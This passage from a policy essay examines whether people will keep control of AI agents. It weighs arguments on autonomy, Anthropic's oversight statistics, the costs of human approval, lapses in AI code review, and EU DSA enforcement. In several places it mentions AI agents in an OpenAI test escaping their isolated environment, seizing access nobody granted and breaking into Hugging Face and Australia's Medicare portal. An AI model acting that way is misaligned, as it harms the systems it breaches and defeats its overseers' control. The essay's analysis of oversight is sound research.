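The training pauses lasted between 11 days and a planned six weeks or more. A stop of several years would be a different kind of decision, because a company might lose its staff, customers and investors in that time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown would probably need international agreement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely,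 but nothing the company has done so far has tested that promise.

The voluntary pauses also don't show how a company would respond to a long stop that applied only to it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause, what to leave running and when to resume. A company ordered to stop might have none of these choices, and every week of the stop would help its competitors. The June order singled out Anthropic, but it lasted only 18 days and left the company's older models available.

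A common limit would reduce this disadvantage. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that he was not announcing an agreement between companies. It also points out a problem with one of the measures he proposed, which is how well a model predicts text. Developers use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without improving that score. Competitors could therefore suspect a company of cheating even if its score stayed within the limit.

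Stopping a service that hospitals or electricity grids rely on would be harder still, because stopping it could kill people. Suppose an alarm implies a 5% chance that a system will cause 200 deaths, or ten expected deaths. If switching it off would lead to 12 deaths from delayed treatment, leaving it on would do less harm. If a tested fallback would reduce those 12 deaths to one, switching it off is clearly better. Hospitals can find out which situation they are in before an emergency by running one department at a time without the system, with extra staff on hand, and recording what goes wrong.

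## Whether AI systems would be granted excessive autonomy

The cost of stopping an AI system depends partly on how much work people have handed over to it. Sceptics about AI catastrophe expect people to be careful enough about this to stay in control. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it has wide powers to act.
2. It has such powers only if people grant them.
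3. People will not grant them to a system they cannot control.

If all three are true, the quality of the off switch matters much less, because no uncontrollable system will be in a position to do irreversible harm.

Others predict that autonomy will keep growing until it is excessive, even though nobody wants that outcome:

1. Each task that an organisation hands over saves it time or money.
2. Checking the system's work is slow, so people check a smaller share of it as the amount grows.
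3. Competitors hand over the same tasks, so an organisation that holds back falls behind.
4. Many small steps add up to excessive autonomy.

Both sides largely accept the sceptics' first two premises, though these need some qualification. A thousand agents with narrow permissions can have wide powers between them, so a company could grant a lot of autonomy without giving much to any one agent. Agents have also taken access that nobody granted them, as in the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents in that attack were in a test where OpenAI had given them tools, computing power and long periods without supervision. A system still seems to need people to grant it something before it can take more.

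### The business case for keeping control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that people will hold back from granting AI systems excessive autonomy. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and think people can keep very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They see only a limited role for alignment, so their optimism rests mostly on external control.

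Much of their case is commercial. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write, and they expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in charge. They add that organisations try a technology on less important work before they trust it with anything serious. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never be given control of anything important.

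Where the market fails, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation and liability to make companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, has been aggressive without failing. The Cruise case is still good evidence, because the loss of its licence shows how carelessness led to commercial failure.

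The essay also discusses social media, where this did not happen. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal looks more like social media, because the victim might never have discovered it without OpenAI's e-mail.

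Another of their examples counts against the claim that systems must prove themselves before people trust them. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why organisations adopt AI slowly in dangerous settings, but hospitals had started using the tool before anyone had shown that it worked there.

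Their argument also leaves out some of the people most likely to grant AI excessive autonomy. It excludes military AI because of its secret capabilities and different pressures. This is a large exception, since armed forces compete harder than most companies and are harder to sue. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. It proposes making society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses.

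If 10,000 organisations run AI agents and only one in a thousand is reckless, ten of them will grant too much autonomy, however sensible the rest are. Whether ten are enough to cause a catastrophe depends on how much damage a system can do from one organisation's computers.

### Errors a business can afford

An unreliable agent can be profitable if its mistakes are cheap or somebody else pays for them. Suppose a company uses an agent for 10,000 tasks a month. Each task saves $5, but one in a hundred goes wrong and costs the company $300 to fix. The agent saves $50,000 a month and its 100 failures cost $30,000, so the company still gains $20,000.

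If each task also carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster that costs other people $1 billion, the expected harm is $100 per task, or $1 million a month, fifty times what the company gains. But the company could expect to run the agent for about 83 years before causing a disaster, so nothing in its own experience would suggest a problem. If 100 companies did the same, one of them would cause a disaster about every ten months.

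Trying the agent on less important work first would not reveal the danger either. To be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in ten million tasks, the company would have to complete about 30 million tasks without one. At 10,000 a month, this would take 250 years.

Liability could solve the problem if someone saw enough cases to price the risk. An insurer that covered all 100 companies would have to charge each about $1 million a month, and none would keep using the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this outcome, but it requires the law to hold the companies responsible and investigators to trace each disaster to an agent. Liability also fails if a disaster is too large for any insurer to cover.

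So the market discourages frequent, visible mistakes much more than rare and terrible ones. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Such measurements would help buyers avoid agents that fail often, but detecting a one-in-ten-million failure would take an enormous number of tests.

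### Small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that current trends and incentives could lead people to lose their influence over the most important systems in society, even if no AI system is hostile or seizes control and there is no sudden advance in capability. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe.

An off switch would offer little protection against this. Each system might work as its operators intended and stop on command, so there would be no misbehaviour to detect. People would lose control because they had come to depend on the systems too much to turn them off, like the office in the earlier example that gave up its old way of working.

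*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because building advanced AI requires working factories, power grids and governments, and progress might slow if human institutions decayed badly enough. People can also push back when they see what is happening, as American politicians did after the incidents of 2026. The scenario is most convincing where each loss of influence is too small or too convenient for anyone to object to.

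Small reductions in oversight can add up. Suppose a task has five approval steps, each of which catches half of the mistakes that reach it. Together they let through about 3% of mistakes. If a company removes the steps one at a time, the share rises to 6%, 13%, 25%, 50% and then 100%. Each removal saves the same amount of work but lets through twice as many extra mistakes as the one before.

A company that counts its mistakes would notice this and probably stop partway, which is the "natural check" on handing over too much that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A company that learns of its mistakes months later might make all five cuts before it sees the first bad results. So small steps are most likely to lead to excessive autonomy when mistakes take a long time to discover.

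In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and co-authors argue that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They therefore oppose developing fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

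This definition makes the limit depend on whether the constraints hold. OpenAI's agents in July were nominally semi-autonomous because the company had confined them to an isolated environment. Once they got out, they ran code beyond those constraints, though nobody had decided to make them fully autonomous. A rule against building fully autonomous agents would not have caught this unless it also required developers to show that their constraints worked.

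The limit is also a weak defence against gradual change. If risk rises steadily as people give up more control, much of the danger may lie just below full autonomy, where the limit still permits agents. It is more useful for ruling out designs with no constraints, which some developers might otherwise sell as a feature.

### How much autonomy people grant now

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, a tool for writing software, and on about a million individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. The paper uses "autonomy" loosely, to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight.

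| What Anthropic measured | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts | Typically about 45 seconds; the cut-off for the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months | A faster model does more in the same time |
| Sessions in which the user lets Claude Code act without any manual approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions | Approval is the default setting, and cautious users may have stopped using the product |
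| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Users may interrupt to redirect the work, not to prevent harm |
| Agents' actions with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones | Claude judged this, and sometimes saw involvement where there was none |
| Agents' actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% | Anthropic cannot see everything its customers' systems do |

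Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every action. The rise in interruptions supports this, but the reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons are watching the quality and pace of the work, and might not notice a dangerous action that looked like progress.

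Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as an important kind of oversight. It is useful, but it isn't external control, because it relies on the model to ask. A model that had the wrong aims, or was confident but mistaken, might not ask when it mattered.

These results partly support the sceptics, because people seem to be granting the most autonomy where mistakes do the least harm. Few groups of actions combined high autonomy with high risk, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the work before they use it.

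The other side can point to the fall in human involvement on complex tasks, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Even 0.8% of the roughly one million actions sampled is about 8,000 irreversible actions. At Anthropic, the average number of times people intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People there checked less because the system had improved, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but the improvement is little evidence about rare ones.

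Anthropic also found that people grant models less autonomy than the models could handle. It compared the Claude Code figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The two are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate measures how hard a task is for people and the Claude Code figures measure how long the model runs. But capability has kept rising, and by June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was citing METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Unless people delegate much more, the gap will have grown, and so will the commercial reward for closing it.

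Use of such tools has grown. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures measure how much people use agents, but not how much those agents may do without approval.

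*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, comes from outside the AI companies, though it too relies on what organisations report about themselves. It found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

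IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that drew 1,719 responses. No more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any one business function, and in manufacturing the share was 3%. This fits the sceptics' view that agents spread slowly, especially into work with physical consequences. But the figures provide little evidence about autonomy, because they don't distinguish agents that need permission for every step from agents that need none.

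The survey can help test the claim that each delegation pays. About 37% of respondents reported some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. Large companies expanded their use of agents, but the share of organisations that saw a benefit in their earnings did not rise. If companies soon cut back on agents that don't pay, the market check that sceptics describe is working. If they keep expanding because they expect a later benefit or fear falling behind, they could grant too much autonomy before anyone has shown that it is profitable or safe.

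AI's slow spread so far may not continue. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch. When they wrote their essay, they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks with serious consequences, and such adoption would count against their argument.

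### Approving 30,000 requests an hour

The obvious way to limit an agent's autonomy is to require a person to approve its actions. A company running 30,000 agents at once, each requesting approval once an hour, would need 500 reviewers on duty if each reviewer could handle 60 requests an hour. Filling those posts around the clock would take about 2,100 employees working 40 hours a week.

Both the request rate and the review rate are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them:

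| Requests per agent per hour | Reviewers on duty at one minute per request | Reviewers on duty at ten minutes per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 60 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

If each agent makes a request every minute, a company needs at least one full-time reviewer per agent, which eliminates most of the savings from using agents. A large company could afford 500 reviewers, but each would have only about a minute per request, which is very little time to judge whether a change to an unfamiliar computer system is safe.

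The company could ask for approval only when an action is irreversible. If each agent takes 60 actions an hour and 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, reviewers would face 14,400 requests an hour. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 240 people instead of 30,000. But something has to recognise an irreversible action before the agent takes it. If software does this, the company relies on that software for every action that goes ahead without approval.

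Reviewers also get little practice at rejecting requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a company that receives 30,000 requests an hour will get about seven dangerous ones a day. But a reviewer who handles 480 requests in an eight-hour shift will see one only about every 208 shifts, or roughly once in a working year. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.999% of the time, and neither the reviewer nor the manager would see much reason to slow down.

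Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails. They argue that either the person starts approving actions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. This is a significant concession to their opponents, who claim that checking is slow and puts those who do it at a competitive disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on controls such as regular audits, giving each system the minimum access it needs, making actions reversible, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit.

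These controls could work at the scale where approval fails. A circuit breaker doesn't get tired, and a limit on an agent's spending applies to the thousandth purchase as well as the first. But a company has to install and maintain these controls. Knight Capital never connected its limit to anything that could block orders, and most organisations in the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to stop a running agent. Many companies already use agents without the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although those controls are available.

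Anthropic also opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, and says regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. It has a commercial interest in this position, since approval steps make its products slower to use. Given the arithmetic, its position still seems right for large numbers of routine actions. But requiring approval may be worth the delay for the few actions that could do great and permanent harm.

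### A company whose reviewers fell behind

Software companies offer the best evidence so far of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Developers normally submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

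The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People left a written comment on only 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

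These percentages understate the change because the total tripled. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025. Its figures are approximate, since they combine shares and growth rates that the researchers measured separately.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
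| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People reviewed more code than before, but there was still about nine times as much that nobody reviewed. The target that led to this covered output but not review. Towards the end of the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. This closely matches the prediction that autonomy grows through small, sensible steps.

The case also offers the sceptics some support. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If automated review was catching the mistakes, the company was right to move people's attention elsewhere. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and the long-term difficulty of maintaining the code.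 A serious flaw that nobody has found yet would not appear in these measures.

Automated review is also a weaker safeguard if the reviewing model tends to miss the same mistakes that the coding model makes. Combining the coding model's error rate with the reviewer's detection rate as if they were independent would then overstate the protection, as with the correlated checkpoints discussed earlier. Companies could reduce this risk by using a reviewing model from a different developer, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

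The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' spending on the tools, so other companies may change more slowly. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By the study's cautious estimate, AI raised each developer's output by 46%, measured in pull requests. Pull requests don't measure usefulness, but if the extra work was useful, the spending was low compared with an engineer's salary, which supports the claim that delegating work to AI is worth the money.

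Human code review has also become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the growing review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. It also reports that some developers want people to remain accountable at every step, while others see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains. The company StrongDM has instructed its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

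People who review AI-written code don't seem careless with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments than others and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. The larger problem is that much AI-written code goes unexamined. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all, and that people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently.

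Human control is easier to maintain over code than over many other kinds of work, because people can test code before use and usually undo a bad change. Reviewing medical decisions or financial transactions would be harder. Reviewers would also often have more to lose from a mistake, so their employers might hold out longer against the pressure to grant AI systems more autonomy.

### Whether operators find out in time

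Few people would knowingly give wide powers to a system they could not control. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on operators knowing when they are losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect operators to learn this from early failures. Those who predict excessive autonomy expect the warnings to come too late for operators to withdraw that autonomy, or the losses to fall on someone else.

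The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July despite the warning signs, but paused some training and expanded its monitoring after the attack on another company, Hugging Face. It did learn from failure, but only after a serious one.

Companies could test their reviewers by mixing harmless copies of dangerous requests into the normal flow and recording how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly. If the rejection rate stayed high after months of work and under heavy loads, human approval would be a better limit than we would expect from the arithmetic. The same test would work for automated reviewers and would show whether they miss the same requests as people do.

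Regulators or insurers could also collect yearly figures on what agents are allowed to do. The most useful would be the share of agents in hospitals, banks and power companies that can take irreversible actions without approval. Anthropic's study does not provide this figure because it covers only one developer's customers and mostly software work. If the sceptics are right, the share should rise only where operators have measured an agent's reliability, and stay lowest where mistakes do the most harm. If it rises just as quickly where operators have not measured reliability, competition is probably driving it.

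Operators' responses to accidents would be even more informative. Each accident should prompt them to withdraw some of the system's permissions, and investigators could check a year later whether operators had restored those permissions and whether anything had changed to make them safer. Investigators could also record who paid for the damage. If operators usually restore permissions without such changes while other people bear the losses, then neither experience nor liability is limiting autonomy.

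## How software platforms are overseen

People who expect regulators to supervise AI as they supervise other software can point to a working example in the oversight of large online platforms, such as social networks, search engines and marketplaces. The European Union regulates these platforms under its *Digital Services Act* (DSA) of 2022. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the Act against the largest services and has finished enough cases to show how quickly this kind of oversight works.

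### From designation to a court order

The strictest rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The law professor Peers (2026) explains that this is 10% of the EU's population. The Commission designated its first 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, in April 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (2023). By the end of August 2026 it had designated 28.

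A newly designated service has four months to meet its extra duties. Every year, the company must assess the risks that its service poses to society and take steps to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, mental health, elections and public security. The company writes the assessment itself, but an outside auditor must examine the service every year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

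Outside researchers can also look for problems. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers can request a company's data to study these risks or check whether its remedies are adequate. Other researchers have a right to data that is already public on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

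If the Commission suspects that a company has broken the rules, it can take increasingly forceful steps:

1. Request information, or order the company to preserve its records.
2. Open formal proceedings.
3. In urgent cases, impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while it investigates.
4. Publish preliminary findings, which the company can answer.
5. Accept binding commitments from the company, or find a breach and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.
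6. As a last resort, seek a temporary suspension of the service through a court.

The last step is the closest thing in the DSA to an off switch, but the Commission cannot use it alone. It has to ask the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base to go to a court. Before asking, the Commission must give interested parties at least 14 working days, or nearly three weeks, to comment, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

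The European Commission's list of its enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026, contains no request for a suspension and no interim measures, though it does include one threat to impose such measures.

### TikTok Lite and X

The European Commission threatened to impose interim measures in April 2024 over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app for slow internet connections. TikTok had released it in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for activities such as liking videos and following creators. The Commission was worried that the programme would be addictive. It requested information on 17 April, then opened proceedings and announced the planned measures on 22 April.

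TikTok suspended the programme within two days. It later promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The European Commission (2024) made these promises legally binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case. Newsday reports that TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law.

This is a good result for the regulator, which got the feature withdrawn before proving anything. But TikTok gave up only a new feature in two countries and kept the app itself, so the case is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a demand that threatened its main business.

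The case against X, Elon Musk's social network, moved much more slowly. The Commission opened it on 18 December 2023, published preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X sold a blue checkmark that misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams. X's archive of advertisements was also unreliable and hard to examine, and the company failed to give researchers the access to data that the DSA requires.

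The case took 718 days to reach a fine, 511 of them after the Commission had published its preliminary findings. Most of the delay therefore came from answering, proving and deciding the case rather than from noticing the problem.

The fine alone did not change the product. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to correct the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and researchers' access, and gave it six months to carry the plan out. If X keeps to this schedule, it will correct those breaches by January 2027, about 37 months after the case opened.

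The remedy may still fall short. A board of national regulators told the Commission in June that the plan was insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The Commission says it responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account. X offered nothing new on the checkmark. A Commission spokesman said the company had already changed the label from "verified" to "Premium", according to ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta las medidas correctivas propuestas por X tras imponerle una multa* (2026).

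Other completed cases look more like X than TikTok Lite:

| Case | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | Fine of €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 574 |
| X | 18 December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 718 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Fine of €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 858 |
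| Meta's tools for reports and complaints | 30 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | 944 |

A long case can make it profitable to break the rules. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion has an unlawful feature that earns it €1 million a day in extra profit. If the case takes 718 days, as the one against X did, the feature earns €718 million before the decision. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so the company would still be €118 million ahead. These figures are invented, and a real company would also weigh its reputation and the risk of further penalties. A regulator can correct the incentive by deciding faster as well as by imposing larger fines. If the same case took a year, the maximum fine would leave the company €235 million worse off.

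### ChatGPT and Grok

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

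The Commission, quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, reasons that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had proposed such a designation three years earlier, see it as evidence that the DSA can cover kinds of service that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

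It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Even on that reading, the Act deals with a service that OpenAI offers to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside the company, and a count of ChatGPT's users would not have drawn anyone's attention to them. (AI models themselves fall under the AI Act.)

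X's chatbot, Grok, shows what can happen when a company decides for itself which systems to assess for risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, people could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to make sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of these images at 23,000 or more. By then X had produced three yearly risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a possible risk.

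Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok whether it was part of X's service or a related system. One of X's reports classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The yearly audits had not led X to assess Grok. Auditing a company's safeguards is of limited use if the company can leave out the product that most needs them.

The Commission opened an investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026. It had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, more than ten months later. Much of the harm had probably happened before the investigation began.

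### Whether it has worked for platforms

Defenders of the DSA can point to changes that companies would probably not have made without it. Meta has promised that Facebook and Instagram users will be able to reach its tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Each service has about 259 million monthly users in the EU, so even a small improvement could affect many people. In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), the digital rights group EDRi called the fine against X proof that the law "can bite".

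Critics say the Commission has been too hesitant. By early December 2026, it had opened more than a dozen proceedings and made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 instances, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. The Commission replies that its decisions must hold up in court, and that it aims to improve services rather than impose fines. Companies, by contrast, complain that the Commission is too harsh. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its improvements, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

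The Commission's reply is reasonable for disputes like the one over X's checkmark, where it had to show that a design was deceptive. It is weaker for Grok. As Vergnolle points out, child sexual abuse material is clearly illegal, so if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA there, it will struggle with more contested harms such as disinformation. Interim measures would let the Commission limit the damage before it finished proving its case, but it has threatened them only once, over reward points. The American government is also pressing the Commission to enforce the DSA less.

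The number of fines measures how active the regulator is, but not whether the platforms have become safer. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to introduce its new reporting tool, so researchers could compare how many reports of illegal content users submit before and after, and what share of them are correct. For AliExpress, they could buy a random selection of toys and cosmetics each year and test how many are unsafe.

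### The American law on TikTok

The United States also tried something much closer to an off switch on TikTok. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The law's restrictions applied to the companies TikTok depended on. If ByteDance did not sell by 19 January 2025, app stores could no longer distribute the app to Americans, and hosting companies could no longer help run it.

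The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline for American users late the following day, but service began to return within hours, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January, his first day in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and later extended the delay several times. ByteDance gave up majority control of the American business only in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

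By the deadline, nearly everything that an off switch needs was in place. The law named its target, the Supreme Court had upheld it, and the brief shutdown had shown that the app could be turned off. The remaining obstacle was that the app had around 170 million American users, and a new president did not want to take it away from them. This is the problem of dependence again, on a national scale, where a power to shut down a product can go unused because so many people use the product.

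ByteDance would probably not have given up control without the law. In the TikTok Lite case, a threat also achieved what the regulator wanted. But a threat takes time to work, and in the American case the government allowed an extra year. That delay was tolerable only because the danger was gradual, or because the government no longer believed in it. Legislators who want a shutdown power for emergencies cannot assume that officials will use it just because a court would let them. They could require officials to decide by a deadline and publish their reasons if they decide not to act, which would at least make it harder for officials to quietly do nothing.

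### What platform oversight assumes

Oversight that takes two years can still be worthwhile, because the harm that platforms do usually builds up over many users and a long time. If a feature does the same amount of harm every day and would otherwise stay in use for ten years, a regulator that removes it after 718 days prevents about 80% of the harm. If all the harm is done in the first three days, removing the feature after 718 days prevents none of it. The threshold of 45 million users likewise rests on the assumption that a service with few users can't do much damage. This is usually true of a social network, but an AI agent can do serious damage with one user or none.

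Regulators also assume that a company can change its product when they tell it to. TikTok could withdraw its rewards within two days because it controlled the software and the servers. Even the DSA's last resort, a court order blocking access to a service, relies on central control. Blocking a social network removes most of its influence, even though its software may keep running, because the network affects people mainly when they use it. An AI agent that was sending messages or breaking into computers elsewhere could affect Europeans without their visiting a website.

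Another assumption is that the software does not act on its own initiative. A recommendation algorithm may harm people in ways nobody intended, but it doesn't look for ways round a regulator's order. Jahangir describes human sellers on online marketplaces who do evade controls, by altering their listings or by coming back under new identities after the platform removes their products. The DSA makes the platform responsible for catching them. The platform can do this because it can improve its filters as the sellers' tricks change, and because its own software is not trying to help them.

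Finally, the regulator assumes that it can gather evidence after the event. Advertisements, posts and product listings leave records, so it was no harder in 2025 than in 2023 to prove that a checkmark had misled people in 2023. The Commission can also order a company to keep these records, as it did with TikTok in December 2024, in connection with elections in Romania, and with X the following month.

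This last assumption can also hold for AI agents, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare break-in showed, but only if the records of the agents' actions are complete. Evidence gathered afterwards helps a regulator prevent the next incident but doesn't help the people already harmed, so relying on it makes sense only where society can tolerate the first incident.

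## What oversight of autonomous AI would need in addition

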